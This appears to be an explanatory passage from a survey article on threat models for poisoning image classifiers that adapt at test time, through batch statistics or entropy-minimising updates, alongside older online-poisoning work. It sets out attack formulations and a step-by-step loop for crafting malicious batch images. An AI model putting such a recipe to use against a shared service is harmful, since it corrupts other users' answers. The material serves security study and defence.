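# Threat models for attacks on machine learning models that adapt after deployment

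## How can one user's input change the answer another user gets?

A machine learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually stay fixed after release. Some deployed models, however, keep adjusting their weights, or the averages they use internally, to the unlabelled inputs they receive. This is called test-time adaptation, and it is meant to improve accuracy, since conditions in use often differ from those in training. When several people share one adapting model, an attacker can craft an input that changes the answer another person receives, without touching that person's input.

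The severity of the problem depends heavily on the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, but similar questions apply to language models that learn while in use.

### Frozen and adapting classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class it knows. We can write it as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the picture and $\theta$ is the weights. If $\theta$ is frozen, the answer for $x$ depends only on $x$ and $\theta$. Services run pictures through a model in groups because modern processors are more efficient when they handle hundreds or thousands of examples at a time, as Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*. Grouping saves money but doesn't change a frozen model's answers, so a picture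 gets the same label alone as it does in a group of 200.

An adapting classifier processes inputs together in a test batch, which may include inputs from several users. It changes some part of $\theta$ in response to the batch, then uses the changed version to label each input. The label for $x$ therefore depends on everything else in the batch. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) identified this dependence as the weakness and built the Distribution Invading Attack to exploit it.

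Developers accept this dependence between users because frozen classifiers perform poorly on degraded images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard way to measure this problem. Its ImageNet-C dataset consists of validation images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 object classes, altered by 15 types of algorithmic corruption, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same method to two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. These corruptions are not attacks, because the algorithms generate them without regard to the classifier being tested.

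Each corruption comes at five severity levels, from 1, the lightest, to 5. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 on the grounds that it often hides the object altogether. Wu and colleagues mostly test attacks at level 3, while Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, use level 5, so comparisons between their accuracy figures need to account for the different baselines.

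Cong and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 that labelled 93.0% of clean pictures correctly. With the weights frozen, its accuracy fell to 64.8% under level-5 fog and 19.2% under level-5 contrast changes.

The benchmarks make adaptation look better than it would on more varied inputs, because experimenters normally fill each batch with pictures that share one corruption at one severity. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, defend the practice with cases such as a car in a hailstorm or dirt on a factory camera, where the same damage persists from one picture to the next. Shared corruption is a less obvious assumption for a public service with unrelated users, which is also the setting where one user might attack another.

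### Influence through the batch statistics

The simplest form of adaptation relies on a component called batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Inside an image network, each layer turns a picture into a set of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly some feature appears at each position. Batch normalisation puts these numbers on a common scale. For a batch of $n$ pictures and a channel of height $H$ and width $W$, the layer computes the mean and the variance of all the values $z$ in that channel:

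$$\mu = \frac{1}{nHW}\sum z, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{nHW}\sum (z-\mu)^2$$

It then normalises every value, and rescales the result with two learned numbers, a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat z + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Both sums run over the whole batch, so during training the output for one picture depends on the others. Ioffe and Szegedy called this dependence "neither necessary nor desirable during inference", so for deployment they replaced $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with fixed values estimated from the training data. An ordinary deployed classifier therefore treats each picture separately.

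Test-time batch normalisation recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on each test batch instead of using the values from training, and leaves everything else unchanged. Nado and colleagues describe it as a one-line change to the code. Fog shifts the values inside the network away from the range that later layers learned to handle, and normalising with the foggy batch's own mean and variance brings them back. Schneider and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% when the statistics were computed from every picture with the same corruption. With eight pictures at a time, and the training statistics mixed in to steady the estimate, accuracy was 48.6%.

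Suppose one picture in the batch produces very large values in some channel. These raise the mean, so every other picture comes out lower when measured against it, even though its pixels haven't changed. The variance also grows, which shrinks the differences between the ordinary pictures. The next layer computes its own mean and variance from these shifted values and may shift them further. If the total shift moves another user's picture across the boundary between two classes, its label changes. A single odd picture among 200 will rarely do this by accident, but an attacker can search for pixel values whose effects add up in a chosen direction, and can submit several such pictures.

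Operators cannot stop recomputing the batch normalisation statistics and keep the benefit of adapting. When Wu and colleagues ran other adaptation methods with the fixed training statistics, accuracy dropped by roughly 15% to 50% across the three benchmarks. Some models avoid the issue, however. Networks without batch normalisation have no such statistics to disturb, and some very heavily trained networks gain little from recomputing them. Schneider and colleagues saw the gains disappear in models pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Nado and colleagues likewise report mixed results with pre-training, and weaker results on more natural kinds of shift.

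### Influence through the weights

A model can also keep learning in the usual way, by taking gradient steps. In each step, it computes a loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing, and adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the loss. Users send pictures without labels, so the model has no correct answers to learn from. Adaptation methods therefore use a loss that needs only the model's own predictions.

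The best-known method is TENT, short for test entropy, from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a batch of $n$ inputs, where $p(c\,|\,x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for input $x_i$, the loss is the average entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p(c\,|\,x_i)\,\log p(c\,|\,x_i)$$

A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of about 0.69, and one split 99 to 1 has an entropy of about 0.06. Lowering $L$ therefore makes the model more confident. Wang and colleagues chose this target because confident predictions tend to be correct more often. But they noted that a model adapting to a single prediction can always reach zero entropy by assigning all the probability to the most likely class. To guard against this, they optimise shared parameters over a whole batch, which also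 lets one user's input change another user's prediction.

TENT handles each batch in a fixed order. It recomputes the batch statistics, makes its predictions, calculates the gradient of the entropy, and then updates only the scale and shift numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, in the normalisation layers:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}$$

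Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. These numbers make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, but they affect every picture the model processes. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Wang and colleagues cut the error rate from 40.8% for the frozen model to 14.3%. Recomputing the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%, which accounts for most of the improvement.

In pseudo-labelling, a similar method, the model treats its most probable class for each input as the true label and trains on it. "Soft" versions use the full set of predicted probabilities instead of the single most probable class, and robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) changes the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. An older method, test-time training (TTT), uses a side task instead. It rotates each incoming picture by a multiple of 90 degrees and trains the model to predict the rotation, because better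 features for the side task are expected to help with the main one too.

In all of these methods, a malicious input, which an attacker crafts to influence the adaptation, contributes to the gradient. The model averages the contributions of the whole batch into a single update, and everyone who comes afterwards gets answers from the updated weights. No step checks whether the update helped. An attacker can exploit this because a model can become more confident while becoming less accurate. Even benign inputs, the unaltered inputs of ordinary users, can make the model worse, since it trains on its own confident mistakes and can then make more of them. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field, lists such error accumulation as a risk of entropy minimisation. When Wang and colleagues moved a classifier from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, their own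 method, TENT, raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%. Later methods try to be more selective about which inputs they use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that one of them, EATA, updates only on inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold.

### How long the influence lasts

Under plain test-time batch normalisation, the model recomputes its batch statistics for each batch, so a malicious input can harm only the other inputs in its batch. Gradient updates persist across batches because they change the model's weights. TENT by default updates the weights after making its predictions, so the update first affects the following batch. Wu and colleagues describe adaptation in which the update comes before the prediction, so it affects the current batch as well.

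Statistics can persist too, if the model keeps a running average. Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA), one of the methods that Cong and colleagues attack, takes one picture at a time, makes a small batch of flipped, cropped and rotated copies, and blends their mean $\mu_t$ into the stored mean:

$$\hat\mu_t = (1-m_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t$$

It treats the variance the same way. The weight $m_t$ shrinks to a minimum as pictures arrive. With Cong and colleagues' settings, the first picture replaces about a tenth of the stored mean and the fiftieth about a hundredth. Each user's picture therefore changes the statistics applied to the next user's picture, even though no two users share a batch.

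The effect of malicious inputs can last for a while and then wear off. Cong and colleagues fed a DUA model 500 malicious pictures followed by 500 benign ones, and its accuracy on blurred pictures ended at 66.17%, close to the 66.60% it reached after only 50 malicious pictures and the same 500 benign ones. When the 500 benign pictures came first and the 500 malicious ones after, accuracy ended at 44.43%. Later inputs overwrite earlier ones, so the damage depends on what has arrived since the attack. Recovery takes a fair amount of benign traffic, and anyone who uses the model before then gets worse answers.

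In an experiment, it is easy to confuse an attack that changes what the model learns with one that only affects the current batch. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, object that an attacker who optimises malicious inputs against the benign inputs in the same batch may be exploiting that batch's statistics without teaching the model anything. A high success rate in such a test is weak evidence of harm to later users.

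An operator can stop one batch from affecting later ones by restoring the original weights after every batch. Researchers call this episodic adaptation, as opposed to online adaptation, where changes accumulate. Inputs within a batch still affect one another, so preventing both effects requires the model to adapt to one input at a time and reset after each. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) does this by making several altered copies of a picture, taking one gradient step that makes the average prediction over the copies more confident, answering, and restoring the original weights before the next picture. An attacker's picture therefore cannot change the answer to anyone else's, which is why Wu and colleagues exclude such methods from their attack. They add that single-input methods usually perform worse than batched ones, because one picture provides less information about current conditions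 than 200 do.

| Method | What changes | Can an input affect others in its batch? | Can it affect later batches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing | No | No |
| Test-time batch normalisation | Mean and variance, recomputed each time | Yes | No |
| TENT or pseudo-labelling, online | Mean and variance, plus scale and shift | Yes | Yes |
| TENT or pseudo-labelling, reset after each batch | The same, temporarily | Yes | No |
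| DUA | Running mean and variance | No, each picture is adapted to alone | Yes |
| MEMO | All weights, temporarily | No | No |

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

Attacks through adaptation fit awkwardly into the usual categories. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack alters an input to an already trained model so that the model misclassifies it. A poisoning attack inserts or modifies data during training so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error.

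In test-time poisoning, the attacker acts after deployment and needs no access to the training data, as in evasion, but causes errors on inputs they have not altered, as in training-time poisoning. Wu and colleagues observe that keeping an input safe from tampering protects a user against evasion, and that training on trustworthy data protects a developer against training-time poisoning. Neither precaution helps if another user's upload changes the model after training but before it processes the protected input.

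An attacker who submits inputs to an adapting model is in some ways worse off than one who can alter the training set. Cong and colleagues note that poisoned training data may pass through the model many times and influence all of its weights, whereas an adapting model typically takes one update step on each input, often adjusts only a small share of its parameters, and also adapts to benign inputs that counteract the malicious ones. Trial and error is also harder, because many attacks on frozen models work by repeatedly submitting slightly different versions of an input and observing how the output changes. Su and colleagues point out that this method breaks down against an adapting model, since every query updates the model that the attacker is trying to measure.

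## How is an attacker on a changing model described formally?

A threat model for an adapting classifier specifies the attacker's objective, knowledge and capability. Wu and colleagues describe their Distribution Invading Attack in these terms. Their attacker wants to cause errors on other users' pictures, knows the model's current weights, can read the benign inputs in the batch, and can add a limited number of pictures to it. Changing any of the three elements gives a different attack. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, is therefore hard to interpret without all three.

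Researchers developed this way of describing attackers in work on spam filters and intrusion detectors, years before test-time adaptation. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines a threat model as a profile of attackers' motivation and capabilities, and discusses knowledge as one of the capabilities. For adapting models, it helps to keep knowledge separate, because two attackers may both be able to submit ten pictures while only one can see what other users have sent.

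### Classifying attacks on learning systems

The classification that most later work builds on comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* It has three axes:

- **Influence.** In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data. In an exploratory attack, they probe the model or exploit its existing errors without changing it.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful input past a detector. An availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless.
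- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs.

The axes are independent, so they give eight kinds of attack, although specificity is a spectrum. A causative integrity attack on a spam filter might begin with harmless messages that contain the words of a planned advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words learns to accept these messages, and later accepts the advertisement.

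Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper summarises experiments, first published in 2008, with two causative availability attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam. The indiscriminate attack sends emails containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. The targeted attack sends only words the attacker expects to appear in one particular email. When the attacker had a 50% chance of guessing each word in that email, the attack affected it about as much as a list of 90,000 common words affected legitimate email in general.

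Attacks through test-time adaptation are causative, even though the attacker never touches the developer's training set. The causative and exploratory categories correspond roughly to poisoning and evasion in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

The distinction between integrity and availability carries over less well, because Barreno and colleagues defined it for detectors with two classes, harmful and harmless. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, none of which is the harmful one. Specificity still applies, and it underlies the division between targeted and indiscriminate attacks on adapting classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. Wu and colleagues and Su and colleagues concentrate on attacks that cause errors.

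### The attack as a repeated game

Barreno and colleagues also describe the interaction as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, and the attacker chooses how to influence the training data and later inputs. The algorithm then trains, and its errors on the later inputs determine what each side gains or loses. If the game repeats, both sides remember the earlier rounds and care about their total gain or loss across all rounds.

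An adapting service complicates this game. The service trains and tests the model on the same batch. The model may change while the attacker is still preparing an input. Other users' inputs can counteract the attack, and the attacker may or may not see them.

The notation below is a synthesis. It combines Barreno and colleagues' repeated game with the mixed batches of benign and malicious inputs in Su and colleagues and with the step-by-step update rule in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* by Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019). None of these papers uses it in exactly this form. At each step $t$:

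1. The service holds weights $\theta_t$, including any stored averages.
2. Benign inputs $B_t$ arrive from ordinary users.
3. The attacker has information $I_t$ and follows a strategy $\pi$ to choose at most $k$ malicious inputs, $A_t = \pi(I_t)$.
4. The service adapts to $A_t$ and $B_t$ together, answers with the adapted weights $\tilde\theta_t$, and stores weights $\theta_{t+1}$ for the next step.

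The last step needs two functions, because the weights that produce the answers can differ from the weights that the service keeps:

$$\tilde\theta_t = g(\theta_t,\; A_t \cup B_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = u(\theta_t,\; A_t \cup B_t)$$

In test-time batch normalisation, $g$ replaces the batch statistics and $u$ changes nothing, so an attack affects only the current batch. In TENT, $g$ does the same, but $u$ takes a gradient step on the scale and shift parameters, which carries the attacker's influence into later batches. If the operator resets the model after every batch, $u$ always returns the original weights. The defender's main move in the game is choosing $g$ and $u$.

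The attacker's objective is a loss on the benign inputs, added up over the steps that matter to them:

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(\tilde\theta_t;\, B_t)$$

Here $L$ is small when the model gives the answers the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, $L$ depends on a single benign input, and in an indiscriminate attack it depends on all of them. With $T = 1$, the formula describes an attack on a single batch.

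The attacker knows whatever $I_t$ contains. In Wu and colleagues' white-box setting, it contains $\theta_t$ and $B_t$. In Su and colleagues' grey-box setting, it contains the architecture, the originally released weights $\theta_0$, and the attacker's earlier inputs with the model's answers. A black-box attacker would have only the inputs and answers.

If $I_t$ includes the benign inputs $B_t$, the attacker can search for malicious inputs that work against those particular pictures. Otherwise, the attacker can only minimise the expected value of $J$ over the pictures that users are likely to send.

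Researchers disagree about how much to put into $I_t$. Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one, which they describe as common practice in security research. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security must not depend on keeping its workings secret. The principle clearly covers the adaptation method but less clearly covers the current weights, and Kloft and Laskov concede that a trained model may be harder to obtain. They argue, however, that an attacker on a network detector can reconstruct the model by intercepting roughly the same traffic that the detector learns from.

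Su and colleagues reply, in effect, that a cloud service is different because its weights keep changing on the provider's own machines and customers cannot normally read one another's queries. They argue that assumptions that favor the attacker therefore exaggerate the risk.

Each position suits a different purpose. If a defence withstands every attack available to someone with a large $I_t$, it also withstands attacks from anyone with the same goal and capability who knows less. But a successful attack that relies on a large $I_t$ is weak evidence of the danger from an ordinary customer.

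### Dragging a moving average

Before test-time adaptation existed, several researchers worked out what attackers could do to simpler models that learn continuously. The clearest results are for a detector that stores little more than an average.

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) represent each request to a web server as a point in a space with many dimensions. The detector stores the centre $c$ of the points it has learned from. It accepts a new point $x$ as normal if it lies within a radius $r$ of the centre, and raises an alarm otherwise. Normal traffic changes over time, so the detector moves its centre slightly towards each point it accepts:

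$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful request that currently lies outside the radius. They know the algorithm and all the data, and can send requests but cannot alter anyone else's. The best strategy is to place each malicious point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the harmful request. When the detector accepts the point, it moves its centre and the accepted region with it, so the attacker can place the next point a little further out.

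How quickly this works depends on how the detector forgets. Let $D$ be the distance the centre has moved, in radii, after $i$ malicious points. If the detector gives equal weight to everything it has ever seen, then $n$ grows with each point, and

$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n_0}\right)$$

where $n_0$ is the number of points before the attack. If $n$ stays constant, so that old data gradually loses its influence, then $D = i/n$. Starting from 1,000 points, an attacker who wants to move the centre by five radii needs at least 147,000 malicious points in the first case and only 5,000 in the second. A constant $n$ lets the detector keep up with real changes in traffic, but it also makes the detector much easier to mislead.

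Both formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov then let benign points arrive as well, so that each new point is malicious with probability $\nu$. With constant $n$, the expected displacement never exceeds a fixed limit:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05 radii on average, however long they continue, because benign points keep pulling it back. This assumes that benign traffic stays centred where it began and that the detector accepts all of it.

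The limit was accurate on real web traffic. For one exploit against Microsoft's web server software, the formula predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. In simulation, the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across 20 kinds of exploit, the required share ranged from about 5% to 15%, which could be hard to reach on a busy site.

DUA, the adaptation method that keeps running batch statistics, updates its stored mean with the same formula once its update weight has reached the minimum. Older inputs then lose influence at a fixed rate, so the case that is easier for the attacker applies. The recovery that Cong and colleagues observed after 500 benign images is consistent with benign inputs pulling the average back. The limit does not carry over to DUA, because DUA has no radius outside which it rejects an input, and a classifier's answers depend on its averages through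 many layers.

More rounds of retraining can also reduce the number of points an attacker needs. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues analysed a similar detector that retrains in rounds, using only data supplied by the attacker. Moving its centre by three radii takes at least 27 points with four rounds of retraining, but this lower bound falls to about 7 as the number of rounds grows. Early points shift the region in which later points are accepted, although they also add weight that makes the centre harder to move.

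Slow attacks may also be harder to notice. Huang and colleagues describe poisoning a network traffic detector by adding fake traffic and increasing its volume each week. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the detector missed significantly more attacks within a few weeks. Increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but were stealthier.

### Choosing when to act

An attacker has one obvious direction in which to push an average. Choosing how to attack a classifier that learns from a stream of labelled examples is harder, because altering one example changes every later version of the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this problem for linear classifiers updated with one gradient step per example.

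They distinguish attackers by when the classifier's errors matter to the attacker. A semi-online attacker cares only about the final classifier, for example when a company trains on a stream of data and then deploys the result. A fully online attacker cares about the sum of the errors along the way, because the classifier is in use while it learns. In the notation above, the semi-online objective is only the last term of $J$, while the fully online objective includes every term. An adapting service resembles the fully online case, unless the attacker cares about only one particular moment.

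Both attackers know the algorithm, its settings, any defences, and the entire stream in order, including examples that have not yet arrived. They may alter at most $K$ examples. Wang and Chaudhuri find good alterations by computing how a change to each example would affect all the later updates.

The experiments used streams of 400 examples, including images of handwritten digits and a set of spam emails. Attackers who used the order of the stream generally did more damage than those who ignored it. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, semi-online attackers altered examples near the end of the stream, while fully online attackers tended to alter earlier ones. When the learning rate fell quickly, both mainly altered examples near the beginning, because later examples barely changed the model.

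The final classifier was also easier to damage than the whole sequence. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that it depends heavily on a few examples, and they recommend averaging over many past versions of a model to reduce the influence of any small set of inputs.

Their attacker's knowledge of the future is unrealistic for a public service. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) uses the same two names, but its fully online attacker knows only the stream so far and can add malicious examples only at positions fixed in advance. "Fully online" therefore describes only the attacker's objective in the earlier paper, but also covers the attacker's information and capability in the later one.

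### Planning without knowing the future

The value of knowing the future is something that Zhang and colleagues measured directly. Their attacker knows the update rule, the initial weights and the data so far, but neither the coming data nor the distribution that produces it. At each step the attacker may replace the newest example $z_t$ with an altered one, $a_t$, and pays a cost for doing so:

$$\text{cost}_t = \lambda\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t)$$

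Here $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker altered the example, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The attacker minimises the total over time, with later steps counting slightly less. This makes poisoning a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system through repeated small interventions.

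To solve this problem, the attacker simulates future examples by sampling from the data already seen, plans a sequence of alterations based on them, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next real example arrives. Engineers use the same method, called model predictive control, to run industrial plants.

In one experiment, the attacker targeted a clustering algorithm that learns the centres of two groups of unlabelled points, and tried to push the centres away from their true positions. With no attack, the total cost over 500 steps was 3,643, all of it from the model's distance from the attacker's goal. An attacker who minimised only the immediate cost reached 3,372. An attacker who planned ahead reached 1,265, close to the 1,256 reached by an idealised attacker who knew the whole future. The planning attacker accepted large costs early on to move the centres into place, and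 then needed only small alterations to hold them there.

The pattern held on real data. The planner matched the idealised attacker on all seven datasets where it could plan 80 steps ahead. It did worse on three others, where a limit on computing time restricted it to 20 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on what the attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. If the attacker's estimate differs from the true distribution by $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is at most

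$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step and $\gamma$ is the factor by which later costs shrink. The bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the experiments, it falls below the largest possible total cost only when $\varepsilon$ is under about 0.01. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that an attacker can manage without foresight.

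They also depend on the data coming from one fixed distribution, so that past data is a good guide to future data. But operators use test-time adaptation when they expect conditions to change. A sudden change would make the attacker's plans less reliable, but it could also make the model rely more on recent inputs, which would help the attacker. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

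Differences in terminology also make it harder to compare these results with attacks on adapting classifiers. Zhang and colleagues call an attack "targeted" when it drives the model's weights towards chosen values. Barreno and colleagues use the word when the attacker has chosen a particular input, and Wu and colleagues require both a particular input and a particular wrong label.

The attackers also differ in what they can see. In all the work on online learners described below, the attacker sees the benign data, at least up to the present, whereas Su and colleagues assume an attacker without that access.

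| Work | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | Algorithm, all data so far, current centre | Add points, in one version only as a fixed share of traffic |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | Algorithm and the entire stream, including the future | Alter up to $K$ examples |
| *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses*, fully online attacker | Model and the stream so far | Add examples at fixed positions |
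| Zhang and colleagues | Update rule, initial weights, the stream so far | Alter each example as it arrives, at a cost |
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights, benign inputs in the batch | Add a limited number of pictures to the batch |
| Su and colleagues | Architecture, initial weights, answers to their own inputs | Add pictures to part of the stream |

### Limits on what the attacker can do

The most common limit is the share of the batch that the attacker supplies. Wu and colleagues report attacks in which 5% of the pictures are malicious, or 10 in a batch of 200. The attacker's share of all traffic can be much smaller. If those 10 pictures appear in only one batch out of 100, they make up 0.05% of what the service receives. For an attack on a single batch, getting the pictures into the same batch as the victim's may be harder than supplying enough of them.

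Barreno and colleagues recount a 1993 result by Kearns and Li that gives a rough sense of when an attacker's share of the training data becomes dangerous. If a learner must reach some error rate $\varepsilon$, an attacker with arbitrary control over a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples can in general prevent it from doing so. For a 10% error rate, that share is about 9%. The result belongs to a formal model of learning that does not cover every system, and it concerns overall error, so an attacker who wants only one wrong answer may need to control much less.

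A second constraint is how far a malicious input may depart from an ordinary one. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues require only that the input be a valid image, since the attacker submits it openly and does not alter the victim's image. An operator who inspected the batch might notice such images, so Wu and colleagues also test two ways to disguise them. The first limits how much any pixel value can change, for instance to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 (an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255). The second makes the change look like a natural corruption such as snow. Su and colleagues likewise add noise, up to a fixed size, to ordinary images.

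Models that learn from streams often have a similar limit built in. Kloft and Laskov's detector ignores any point outside its radius, and Wang and Chaudhuri's learner moves every example into a fixed range before training on it. Without such a limit, an attacker could use a single enormous value to move an average or a set of weights as far as they liked.

The number of queries matters because an attacker may want to test inputs before using them. Su and colleagues point out that repeated queries from one user could trigger an alarm, so they count every input the attacker sends, malicious or not, against the same query budget. Their attacker prepares malicious inputs on a surrogate model, a local stand-in for the deployed one, and updates it using the deployed model's answers to inputs the attacker was submitting anyway. An attacker who has the current weights can run the whole search for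 malicious inputs offline, without using any queries.

Finally, a threat model should specify when malicious inputs arrive. Su and colleagues call an attack offline if the attacker submits everything before the service starts adapting to ordinary users, and online if malicious and benign inputs arrive together. In the game, $B_t$ is empty during the opening steps of an offline attack. Su and colleagues classify Cong and colleagues' attack as offline and consider this order less realistic, because the attacker would need to be the service's only user for a while.

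In an offline attack, the attacker faces no interference at first, but later benign inputs can undo the damage, as they did in Cong and colleagues' experiments with DUA. When the learning rate stayed high enough, Wang and Chaudhuri's semi-online attackers avoided this by making their alterations at the end of the stream.

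## What do targeted and indiscriminate attacks try to do, and how far do they succeed?

The threat model for the Distribution Invading Attack mostly favours the attacker, who knows the model's current weights and can read the benign inputs in the batch. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might have such access. The attacker cannot see the training data or interfere with training, but doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

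Wu and colleagues published the attack in 2023 and presented it as the first study of such risks in test-time adaptation. Later work has largely kept their distinction between targeted and indiscriminate goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one benign input and one wrong label, and succeeds if the model assigns that label to the input. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to raise the error rate on all the benign inputs in the batch. A stealthy targeted attack must also keep other users' answers close to normal.

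### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker has to choose malicious inputs knowing that the model will adapt to them before it answers. This puts one optimisation problem inside another. Let $A$ be the malicious inputs and $B$ the benign ones. The model's parameters fall into three groups: the scale and shift numbers that adaptation updates, $\phi$; the batch means and variances, $s$; and everything else, $\rho$, which stays fixed. The attacker solves

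$$\min_{A}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\phi^*, s, \rho)$$

where

$$s = \{\mu(A\cup B),\ \sigma^2(A\cup B)\}, \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\, L_{\text{adapt}}(A\cup B;\ \phi, s, \rho)$$

The outer level is the attacker's choice of pictures, and the inner level is the model's adaptation. In TENT, for example, $L_{\text{adapt}}$ is the average entropy of the predictions. Most methods take a single gradient step on $\phi$ rather than solving the inner problem fully.

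Only the attack loss changes with the goal. For a targeted attack on input $x^*$ with wrong label $\dot y$, it is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{targeted}} = -\log p(\dot y \mid x^*)$$

where $p$ is the probability from the adapted model. The loss falls to zero as the model becomes certain of the wrong label. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker instead lowers the probability of the correct label $y$ across all the benign inputs:

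$$L_{\text{indiscriminate}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \log p(y \mid x)$$

This second loss needs the correct labels, which the users don't send. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reran both attacks in *MedBN*. They state the assumption that the attacker knows the labels, and treat their attacker as a worst case. Someone who can read the batch could probably label 200 pictures by eye, so the assumption gives such an attacker little extra power. The loss is also only a stand-in for the number of errors, because it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in an answer that is already wrong.

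### Why the attacker can ignore the gradient step

Solving both levels together is expensive. The attacker has to work out how each pixel changes the gradient of the adaptation loss, how that gradient changes the scale and shift numbers, and how those numbers change the answers. Wu and colleagues avoid most of this by observing that one small step barely moves $\phi$. They treat $\phi$ as unchanged, which leaves a single-level problem:

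$$\min_{A}\; L_{\text{attack}}(\phi, s(A\cup B), \rho)$$

The malicious inputs now act only through the batch statistics. Because $L_{\text{adapt}}$ no longer appears, the attacker doesn't need to know whether the service runs TENT, pseudo-labelling or something else. The attack still works only if the service recomputes its statistics on the test batch. For networks without batch normalisation, the attacker has to restore the inner step.

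The search for malicious pictures then runs as a loop on the attacker's own copy of the model:

1. Put the current malicious pictures into a batch with the benign ones.
2. Run the batch through the network, recomputing the mean and variance at every normalisation layer.
3. In the two-level version only, take the adaptation method's gradient step.
4. Compute the attack loss, and trace back how each pixel of each malicious picture affects it.
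5. Move every one of those pixels by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any value that leaves the valid range.

Wu and colleagues repeat this 500 times, which is enough to change a pixel from black to white and most of the way back. The finished pictures may therefore look nothing like the originals unless the attacker limits the changes. The service receives only the finished pictures.

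A calculation for a single layer shows how one picture affects another. Suppose the layer normalises one feature and multiplies it by a weight $w$. If $a$ is the feature's value for one malicious input, then raising $a$ slightly changes the output for the target at the rate

$$-\frac{w}{n\sigma}\left(1 + \hat{x}^*\,\hat{a}\right)$$

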